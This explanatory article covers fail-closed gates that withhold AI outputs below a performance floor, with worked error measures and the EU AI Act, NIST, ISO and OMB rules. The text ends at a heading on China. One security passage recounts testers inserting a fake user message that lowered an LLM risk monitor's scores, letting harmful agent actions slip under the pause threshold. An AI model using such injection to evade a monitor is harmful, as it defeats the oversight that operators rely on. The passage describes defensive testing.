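# Fail-closed safeguards that block AI outputs below a performance threshold, and their validation

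## What a fail-closed safeguard and a performance floor are

A fail-closed safeguard withholds an AI system's output, or stops the system altogether, unless there is positive evidence that the system meets a required level of performance. That level, called the performance floor, is the lowest measured accuracy, robustness or security at which an operator may use the system. Developers and regulators use such safeguards because an AI system's mistakes often look like its successes. A wrong diagnosis has the same format and fluent prose as a right one, so someone has to decide beforehand what happens when the evidence is missing. A fail-open design, by contrast, releases the output when a check fails to run.

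### An example from the railways

Track circuits on American railways are fail-closed. The railway sends a weak current through the two rails of a section of track, and the current holds up a relay (an electrically operated switch). While the relay stays up, the signal can show green. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current flows through them instead of the relay, and the relay drops. The relay also drops if a rail breaks or the power fails. In all these cases, *Signal control circuits; requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the signal to show its most restrictive aspect. Another section of the code, *Principle, closed circuit*, defines the general design as one in which interrupting the circuit puts the equipment into its most restrictive condition.

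A fail-open version would instead switch on a red lamp when a train arrived. If a wire were cut, the lamp would stay dark and the line would look clear, so nobody would learn of the fault until it was too late.

Even the fail-closed version can fail to detect a train. Rust, sand or grease can keep the wheels from making good contact with the rails, so the current keeps flowing beneath a standing train. The code's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* of signal systems allow this if a railway that knows of the condition takes other precautions. Like every AI safeguard built this way, the design protects against missing evidence but not against false evidence.

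Computer security has a version of this rule. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder told designers to deny access by default and state the conditions that permit it, in a passage quoted in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Friday Star Wars* (2005). They credited E. Glaser with the idea, which dates from 1965.

A safeguard that fails closed can still cause harm. An electric bolt that locks when the power fails protects the contents of a room but may trap people inside. In glossary entries from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *fail secure* describes a shutdown that preserves security even if the failure damages something, and *fail safe* describes one that prevents damage even if security suffers. When an AI safeguard closes, the harm is usually the loss of a service that somebody needed. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes fail-closed rules for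 AI agents (systems that act through software tools) but lists delayed care, denied service, downtime and unequal access to scarce reviewers among the harms such rules can cause.

### The four parts of a gate

Engineers call the blocking mechanism a gate. It has four parts. The signal is something measurable, such as a confidence score or a test result. The threshold is the signal value at which the gate changes its decision. The decision rule turns one or more signals into "release" or "withhold". The fallback is what happens when the gate withholds.

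*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes one of the simplest cases. An image classifier produces a label and a confidence value. The system returns the label if the confidence is at or above a threshold, and "don't know" otherwise. The confidence value doesn't have to be a true probability, as long as it is lower for outputs that are more likely to be wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.9 is therefore not the same as a floor of 90% accuracy.

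The fallback needs its own evidence because, as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, rejecting an output does not guarantee that a replacement will appear or that it will be correct. Tan allows the fallback to be a fresh attempt, manual work or referral to a person. Under Zabolotnii's scheme, an agent may also switch to another component, wait in a safe state or stop. If the scheme requires a reviewer and none is available in time, the agent must wait or stop rather than treat the delay as approval.

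A gate with all four parts can still be fail-open, depending on how its decision rule treats "unknown", the result of a check that crashed, timed out or had no data. Zabolotnii gives every mandatory check three possible values, pass, fail and unknown, and permits an action only if every mandatory check passes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built fail-open gates for a simulated airline service agent. The gates block cancellations and changes to existing reservations that break the airline's policy, but if a gate's own code crashes, the agent's action goes ahead. They chose this so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate actions.

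A safeguard can fail open without anyone choosing that behavior. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an ordinary software release gate that reported a pass for about two weeks while some of its checks were not running. A database had not started properly, so neither of the two false-alarm checks ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so it treated missing results as if there were no violations. The repair added a third value, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure, and compared the number of checks run with the number expected, after which the next build failed.

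Tan's case study illustrates the stricter practice. In an analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing, some computed stresses were favourable, but the evidence that the computation was fine-grained enough did not meet the plan's requirements. The workflow therefore did not record a pass on those criteria and sent them to an engineer.

### Whole versions and single outputs

A gate can check a whole version of a system before anyone uses it (a deployment gate) or each output while the system runs (an output gate).

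*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes combining many test results into a readiness score and adding "hard block" conditions that prevent release however good the average is. These conditions include a critical safety failure and missing mandatory compliance evidence. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It labels each test case "promote", "manual review", "block" or, if the case has no results, "not evaluable". It then combines the labels conservatively into a decision on the whole test run.

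The two kinds of gate need different evidence because accuracy is measured over many outputs. A single output is either right or wrong, and usually nobody has the correct answer to check it against when it is released. An instruction such as "block every output below 95% accuracy" therefore cannot be taken literally. It could mean that a version scoring below 95% on a stated test must not go into use, or that an output gate should keep the error rate among released outputs to 5% or less. A developer might meet either requirement and fail the other.

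An output gate has to use a substitute for correctness, such as the model's confidence, agreement between several models or the quality of an input image. Only a measured relation to correctness justifies using the substitute, and that relation is again a property of a population. Tan states that even a gate's statistical guarantee does not establish that any individual output is correct.

Outputs that can be checked directly are a partial exception. For example, a program can measure the geometry of a computer-generated part against a written specification. In Tan's study, an AI-written design program passed 23 such checks. A sound checker shows whether an individual output meets the specification, but the specification may omit something the engineer needed.

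An average success rate can be a poor guide to any single run. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, the cheaper agent, built on the older model GPT-4o mini, completed 29.6% of attempts without gates but succeeded on all five attempts for only 8% of tasks. It completed many tasks on one attempt and failed them on the next, and in 78% of the observed failures no software tool reported an error.

### Accuracy, robustness and security

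A performance floor can apply to any of three properties, which the EU's AI Act also groups together for high-risk systems. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework that NIST is now revising, defines all three.

Accuracy is closeness to the true value, or to the value accepted as true. A model that misses a fracture on a clear X-ray, from the kind of scanner its developer tested it on, has failed on accuracy. NIST says every accuracy figure should come with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use. A floor of "95% accurate" means little without a specified test.

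Robustness means maintaining performance when circumstances change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for language models using a standard statistical method, then changed the mix of questions. The error rate exceeded the agreed limit in up to 47% of trials.

Security is protection against unauthorised access and use, including deliberate attempts to mislead the system. Zabolotnii recounts an attack on the gate itself. A language model scored each of an agent's actions for risk, and the system paused any action that scored three or more out of ten. When testers inserted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below three.

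NIST leaves the choice of measures and the exact threshold values to human judgement. That is reasonable for a general framework, but it means the performance floor has to come from another source.

### Four error measures on 1,000 outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. An output gate releases 700, and 14 of those are wrong. It blocks the other 300, of which 86 are wrong and 214 are correct.

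| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Withheld | 214 | 86 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe the gate:

- Coverage is the share of all cases that the gate lets through: 700 / 1,000 = 70%.
- Selective risk is the error rate among released outputs: 14 / 700 = 2%.
- The false accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the gate releases: 14 / 100 = 14%.
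- The false reject rate is the share of right outputs that it withholds: 214 / 900, or about 24%.

The gate cut the error rate that users see from 10% to 2%. It also withheld 214 correct outputs to stop 86 wrong ones, so about seven in ten cases that reached the fallback already had a correct output.

A useless gate can score well on any one of these measures. A gate that releases every output has full coverage and a false reject rate of zero, while one that releases nothing has a false accept rate of zero. If nothing is released, selective risk is undefined because its formula divides by the number of outputs released, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. Tan therefore requires a minimum coverage alongside any limit on selective risk.

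Combining the numbers into one score does not help much. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Of all questions, the first model gets only 0.05% wrong, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gets only 4.95% right, compared with 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The paper instead compares error rates at equal coverage, meaning when the models answer the same share of questions.

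Moving the threshold trades selective risk against coverage. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv's gate had a selective risk of 0.9% at 79% coverage and 4.9% at 96% coverage. Adding a second check that must also pass is a similar trade. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that it can never increase false accepts or reduce false rejects. In the example, a second check on the 700 released outputs could block some of the 14 false accepts and some of the 686 correct outputs, but could not add to either group.

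Even together, the four figures are incomplete because they depend on how many wrong outputs reach the gate. If the work gets harder and 300 of the next 1,000 outputs are wrong, an unchanged gate with the same false accept and false reject rates will release 42 wrong outputs and about 534 right ones. Selective risk then rises from 2% to about 7%.

They can also hide a high error rate in one group, which is Salem and colleagues' main criticism of overall error limits. Suppose 100 of the 700 released outputs concern a rare type of case, and 12 of the 14 errors are among those 100. The overall error rate is still 2%, but it is 12% for people with the rare type of case.

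Finally, the figures are specific to the test that produced them. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks in their own agent software until none of 209 planted defects got through. Defects from a new family then got through 23.3% of the time.

### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on whether a fail-closed safeguard holds a system to its floor, and they answer different questions.

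- Legal and standards texts: what must a developer or operator show, and has anyone fixed a number?
- Constructed tests: does the gate block the faults that somebody thought to plant?
- Mathematical guarantees: how high can selective risk go, if future cases resemble the labelled cases used to choose the threshold?
- Experiments on models: does a confidence signal separate right outputs from wrong ones well enough to be worth a threshold?
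- Benchmark comparisons: does the developer's measured performance hold up on a test that someone else produced?
- Clinical studies: how often does a medical device withhold a result from real patients, and how accurate are the results it gives?
- Records of deployed systems: do operators keep the checks running, the threshold where they set it and the fallback staffed?

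## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no figure for any of them. The provider (the company or public body that develops a system and markets it under its own name) must choose the measures and thresholds, test against them before release, and publish the accuracy that users can expect. The Act contains no general duty to withhold a doubtful output.

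The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, exam marking, recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency calls. The second is systems covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. A system belongs to this group if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, and the product needs an independent assessment. The Act does not require any particular level of accuracy from systems outside these two groups.

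The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Article 15, the main provision on performance. The paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which predates the amendment, match those in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

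### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it must perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Article 8 gives the word "appropriate" some content. Compliance has to take account of the system's intended purpose, the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and the provider's own risk management. Purpose and state of the art also appear as yardsticks in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74*. (Recitals explain the aims of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties by themselves.)

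The provider also defines the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A product described as reading adult chest X-rays from two named scanners has to perform well in a narrower range of conditions than one advertised for any X-ray.

The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, but it does not define accuracy. The choice of measure can matter more than the required level. Suppose an emergency service receives 10,000 calls, of which 500 are urgent. A system that marks every call as non-urgent is 95% accurate but misses every urgent call. Another system catches 480 of the urgent calls but wrongly flags 1,425 of the others, so it is only about 86% accurate. A legal minimum of 90% accuracy would allow the first system and exclude the second, even though dispatchers would prefer the second.

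Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities. It sets no deadline, and providers do not have to use any benchmarks that result. The paragraph mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested the system against and that users can expect, together with any known circumstances that may affect it. The instructions have to give performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". A provider could therefore argue that an overall figure is enough, even though it can hide a much higher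 error rate in a small group.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, is worded more strictly. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the paragraph does not require such plans. Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries.

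That description comes close to an output gate, but a fail-safe plan is not necessarily fail-closed. A provider may instead choose a backup, which can let outputs continue. A plan that reacts to anomalies also does nothing about a check that never ran, as in Jeon's release gate, yet it would still fit the description in recital 75. An authority might find that such a plan falls short of "as resilient as possible", but it would have to base that argument on general wording.

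Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. This could happen if a system retrains on its own released answers.

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address several kinds of attack:

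- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality.

A gate inside the system needs the same protection. In Zabolotnii's account, a fake user message lowered the risk scores. This is an attempt to change what the system releases, so the paragraph's wording covers it.

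Providers can also rely on other EU law to show that they meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to comply, to the extent that the certificate covers those requirements. A system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as compliant, to the extent that its declaration under that law covers them. The Omnibus copied this second rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. Providers have no comparable way to use another law to show compliance on accuracy or robustness.

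### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to setting a performance floor. Providers must test a high-risk system before it reaches the market, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". On a natural reading, it is a limit on a rate that the provider estimates from a sample, such as a requirement that, with 95% confidence, the system misses no more than 5% of urgent calls.

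If the threshold were not set before testing, a provider that saw a miss rate of 5.6% could decide that 6% was good enough. Article 9 does not expressly forbid the provider to loosen the threshold and test again, but the new threshold would still have to suit the system's purpose. The technical documentation must also record any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the Act's requirements, so an inspector who reads it should be able to see that the provider loosened the threshold.

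Article 9 also requires that the residual risk, the risk left after all precautions, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement. Before release, it will normally be the provider, though an authority may later disagree.

These tests and the rest of the approval procedure form a deployment gate that is formally fail-closed, because a system without the required evidence may not go on sale. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must draw up documentation that demonstrates compliance, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Importers must check that the provider has taken these steps, and must keep the system off the market if they have sufficient reason to think that it does not comply.

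In most cases, the provider assesses its own compliance with the Act. For all Annex III uses except biometrics, the Act prescribes "internal control", an assessment without any outside body. Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. For products under Annex I, the procedure in the relevant product law applies.

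Changing an output threshold later can require a new conformity assessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", and it treats a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance. A provider that expects to adjust its thresholds in use therefore has a reason to describe the permitted range in that assessment.

### Whether the Act sets a number

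The Act sets no minimum accuracy for high-risk systems, no maximum error rate and no confidence value below which they must stop. Its numerical limits cover other matters. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it generally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident.

The Act requires the provider to declare a level of accuracy and to set thresholds before testing. The provider can base the thresholds on its own risk analysis and on outside measurements, but it has to derive them itself, whereas some rules outside the EU specify the number.

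Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not require them to reach or declare any level of accuracy.

### Whether the Act requires a system to withhold outputs

No general provision of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to hold back an output because confidence is low or a check has failed. Article 14, on human oversight, instead requires that the people supervising the system be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. If they do nothing, the output stands. The Act lets providers choose whether to add an output gate as an oversight or robustness measure, though for some systems it may be hard to reach an appropriate level of either without one.

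One rule in Article 14 has a fail-closed form. When a remote biometric identification system reports a match, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule restricts how people use the match, but the system may still display it. However, EU or national law may waive the second check as disproportionate when the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

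The Omnibus added a rule that comes closer to requiring blocking, though it concerns an output's content rather than its accuracy. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited providers from marketing certain systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, the provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. The amending regulation's recitals list output controls and content filters among the possible safeguards, but a provider may choose others, such as cleaning the training data. Even this rule sets no maximum failure rate, requiring only that the safeguards prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

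The table separates the duties from the options and shows who settles the details.

| Matter | Status under the Act | Who settles the details |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Required | Provider, in light of purpose and state of the art |
| Declared accuracy levels and measures | Required | Provider |
| Testing against thresholds set in advance | Required | Provider |
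| Backup or fail-safe plan | Permitted | Provider |
| Gate that withholds doubtful outputs | Permitted | Provider chooses signal, threshold and fallback |
| Means for people to override or stop the system | Required | Provider designs them; the user organisation assigns staff |
| Two-person check of a remote biometric match | Required, with exceptions | The Act, subject to EU or national law |

### When a system in use falls short

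After release, by contrast, a system may stay in use until somebody has reason to think something is wrong, and a lack of evidence does not stop its use.

Suppose the provider of the emergency-call system declares that the system catches 96% of urgent calls, but later data show 91%. The provider should discover the drop, because Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime. Failing to collect the data would breach that duty but would not automatically switch the system off.

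If a provider has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Whether 91% amounts to non-compliance is hard to decide, because the Act does not equate the declared level with the legal minimum. The provider must correct the old figure in the instructions, but if 91% is still appropriate for the system's purpose, it could argue that it need do nothing more. The best reply is that Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, and a fall of five percentage points is hard to call consistent.

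Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must monitor it on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This is the Act's clearest requirement to stop a system in operation. It applies when deployers suspect such a risk, and a drop below the declared accuracy matters only as evidence of one.

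A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody died, and within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system and give it at most 15 working days to do so. If the provider does not comply, they must restrict or prohibit the system on their national market. Under Article 82 they can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so a provider may have to change a system even if it meets every declared threshold.

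### When the rules apply

No provider has to meet Article 15 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

Published sources differ on when the EU adopted the Omnibus. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, which the EU's legal database lists as the date of signature. The regulation's footnotes date the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

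Older systems have a further grace period. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type and model without additional obligations until the design changes significantly. This gives providers an incentive to release before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even though the law is meant to make them keep up with the state of the art.

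The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk rules. It made clear that an AI system is not a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated product. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or efficiency do not have a safety function. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those of Article 15, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

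### Where the standards stand

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies, which write standards explaining how to meet them. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Official Journal cites it, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In principle, the standards could supply the missing numbers.

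In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026 the two bodies had published one standard, and the rest were still in development.

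The published standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to organise design, testing and record-keeping. It can help a provider run tests in an orderly way, but it does not set the accuracy a system should reach in them. The Act places quality management in a different section from the performance requirements of Article 15.

Three unfinished pieces of work bear more directly on a performance floor. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.)

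- prEN 18228, on risk management, requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels.
- prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity.
- The work on accuracy and robustness began as part of prEN 18229, a broader framework for trustworthy AI whose numbering has since changed.

Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable. The draft standard prEN 18228 requires criteria for what is acceptable, but leaves the provider to write them. A provider that follows the draft would have to state its reasoning, which makes the reasoning easier to challenge. But two providers of similar systems could follow the same procedure and set different performance thresholds.

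The Commission may also adopt "common specifications" under Article 41. These are its own technical rules, and they carry the same presumption of compliance. It may do so if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. The bodies have missed their deadlines, so the Commission's power to act now depends on how long a wait is reasonable. Article 41 would allow the specifications to include numerical levels for particular uses.

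### The dispute over "appropriate"

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and a gap between the Act's vocabulary and that of machine-learning research. For example, an engineer writing a test plan for Article 15 could take "consistently" to mean that average accuracy stays the same from month to month, or that the system gives the same quality of answer each time it faces the same task. The airline agent that Reddy and colleagues tested had uneven results on repeated attempts, so it could meet the first definition and fail the second.

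The two demands for resilience are also hard to combine. A provider must make a system as resilient as possible to faults, but achieve only an appropriate level of robustness overall. Read literally, "as possible" sets no upper limit, because a provider can nearly always add another check. Each added check is likely to withhold some correct outputs, and the Act does not specify how much lost coverage is too much.

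In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes a different complaint, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and sees them mainly as a way of buying time. She is right that the substance of Article 15 did not change, since providers will face the same wording in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026. But the changes are more than cosmetic for machinery makers and for companies whose AI features no longer count as safety components.

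The main argument for a flexible level is that one article of the Act covers systems as varied as exam marking, credit scoring, lifts and medical devices. An error rate of 2% might be excellent for one of these and intolerable for another. Even within one use, a single figure can favour the wrong system, as the emergency-call example shows. Providers could also do just enough to reach a fixed level when the state of the art would allow much more.

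The Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models and lets the Commission revise it without a full legislative procedure. Lawmakers could have treated accuracy levels the same way, so the common argument that a number in a statute soon goes out of date is a weaker case for flexibility than the variety of uses. That variety is a good reason not to set one accuracy level for everything, but standards or common specifications could still set separate minimums for particular uses, such as emergency triage and remote face recognition.

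Much therefore depends on who reviews the provider's choice. If an independent assessor examines each threshold and the reasons for it, "appropriate" can be a demanding requirement even without a number. For most uses in Annex III, the Act does not require an independent assessment before release, so an authority investigating a complaint or an accident may be the first outsider to ask why a provider chose a threshold of 91%.

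## What other risk frameworks require, and rules that set numbers

Most AI risk frameworks outside the EU also leave organisations to choose their own performance floor. The main American framework, from NIST, is voluntary and sets no minimum figures. A stricter US government memorandum makes federal agencies stop using certain AI systems that lack required safeguards, but it sets no performance figures either. China's standard for generative AI, however, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of listed kinds of harmful content.

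### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0), published in January 2023, lists outcomes that an organisation should reach, sorted into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It describes validity and reliability as the base on which every other kind of trustworthiness rests. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. It is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

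NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) turns these definitions into numbered outcomes. Under Measure 2.5, the organisation should demonstrate that a system is "valid and reliable" and document how far that finding extends beyond the conditions in which the system was developed.

NIST comes closest to asking for a fail-closed safeguard in Measure 2.6. The organisation should demonstrate that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". In practice, those limits are the range of cases in which someone has shown that the system works. If a chest X-ray system has only processed images of adults, a child's X-ray is outside its limits. To fail safely, the system could withhold the result, attach a warning or send the image to a radiologist; NIST does not specify which. Each option requires a signal that distinguishes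 children's images from adults', so stating the limit in a manual is not enough.

The security outcome, Measure 2.7, is weaker because it calls for evaluating and documenting security and resilience, but not for demonstrating any level of either. On a literal reading, an organisation could satisfy it by recording that its system is easy to attack.

Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" deployed systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. NIST's *Manage*, a page in the framework's companion playbook, adds that deactivation may be necessary when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, or when monitoring detects a danger that nobody can fix in time. It suggests thresholds that trigger a bypass, backup systems to take over, criteria for putting a repaired component back into use, and rules that restrict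 a system's outputs in certain contexts. An organisation that followed all of this would have a signal, a threshold, a decision rule and a fallback, but it would have to choose every value itself.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry guideline sets a tolerance, the organisation should define a reasonable one itself. The text also advises organisations to halt development and deployment safely when the risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring. But the organisation decides whether the risk is unacceptable, and ignoring the advice carries no penalty. NIST also tells readers of the playbook that they can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

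NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice on that document, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those subjects appears in the framework's outcomes on reliability, safety and security. In April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency also released a concept note for a version meant to point operators of critical infrastructure to specific practices.

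NIST has published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI priorities to its general cybersecurity framework. The draft does not replace any existing framework, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, thinks it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. Courts and regulators often use voluntary guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Another NIST draft (2026), open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on AI agents and the defences against them, which gives testers a shared vocabulary.

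### ISO/IEC standards on management and functional safety

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It covers the management of organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation must set a policy, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, choose controls, monitor the results, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. One control is to define how it will verify and validate a system, and by what criteria.

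The standard leaves those criteria to the organisation. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, and the security firm RockCyber presents it as a certifiable addition to the NIST framework. A certificate is evidence that the procedures exist and that people follow them, but not that any particular system reached a particular accuracy.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to what happens around it, such as a guard that stops a machine press when a hand comes near. As a technical report, it describes methods but imposes no requirements. In one method, a non-AI function supervises equipment that an AI system controls. This function keeps the AI system's behaviour within safe limits, and a detection mechanism can switch control to a backup.

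If an AI system chooses a warehouse robot's speed, a simple circuit can cut the motor's power when a scanner detects a person within a metre or when the scanner's signal disappears. Engineers can check that circuit with established methods even if they cannot do the same for the AI. The approach works well when someone can state the safe limits in advance, as with speed and distance. It is much less useful for a diagnosis or a legal summary, because nobody can write down a simple range of safe answers.

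### A US rule that makes agencies stop

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a "high-impact" use does not comply with its minimum practices. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the practices in place.

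An agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. If the vendor will not share the model or its data, the agency must test the system from the outside, for instance by sending queries and observing the outputs.

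The Trump administration kept a version of the Biden administration's stop-use rule. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. When a commenter on the Biden version doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using an AI system, OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act supported the requirement.

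The rule is fail-closed for practices but not for performance. An agency that has not done the testing may not keep using the system. The memorandum directs agencies to have a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but does not define that level. If an agency's test shows that a system for screening benefit claims wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants, the agency has met the testing requirement, and its own officials decide whether 8% is appropriate. The memorandum also requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

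The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and its minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or to pilot projects of limited scale and duration that an agency's chief AI officer has certified. That officer may also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must generally publish a summary. Unlike an ordinary fail-open design, a waiver leaves a record and a named person responsible when a system runs without the usual evidence.

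Only the government can enforce the memorandum. OMB can ask agencies for their documentation, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a wrongly flagged claimant could not rely on it alone to have the system switched off.

### How China specifies a numeric floor

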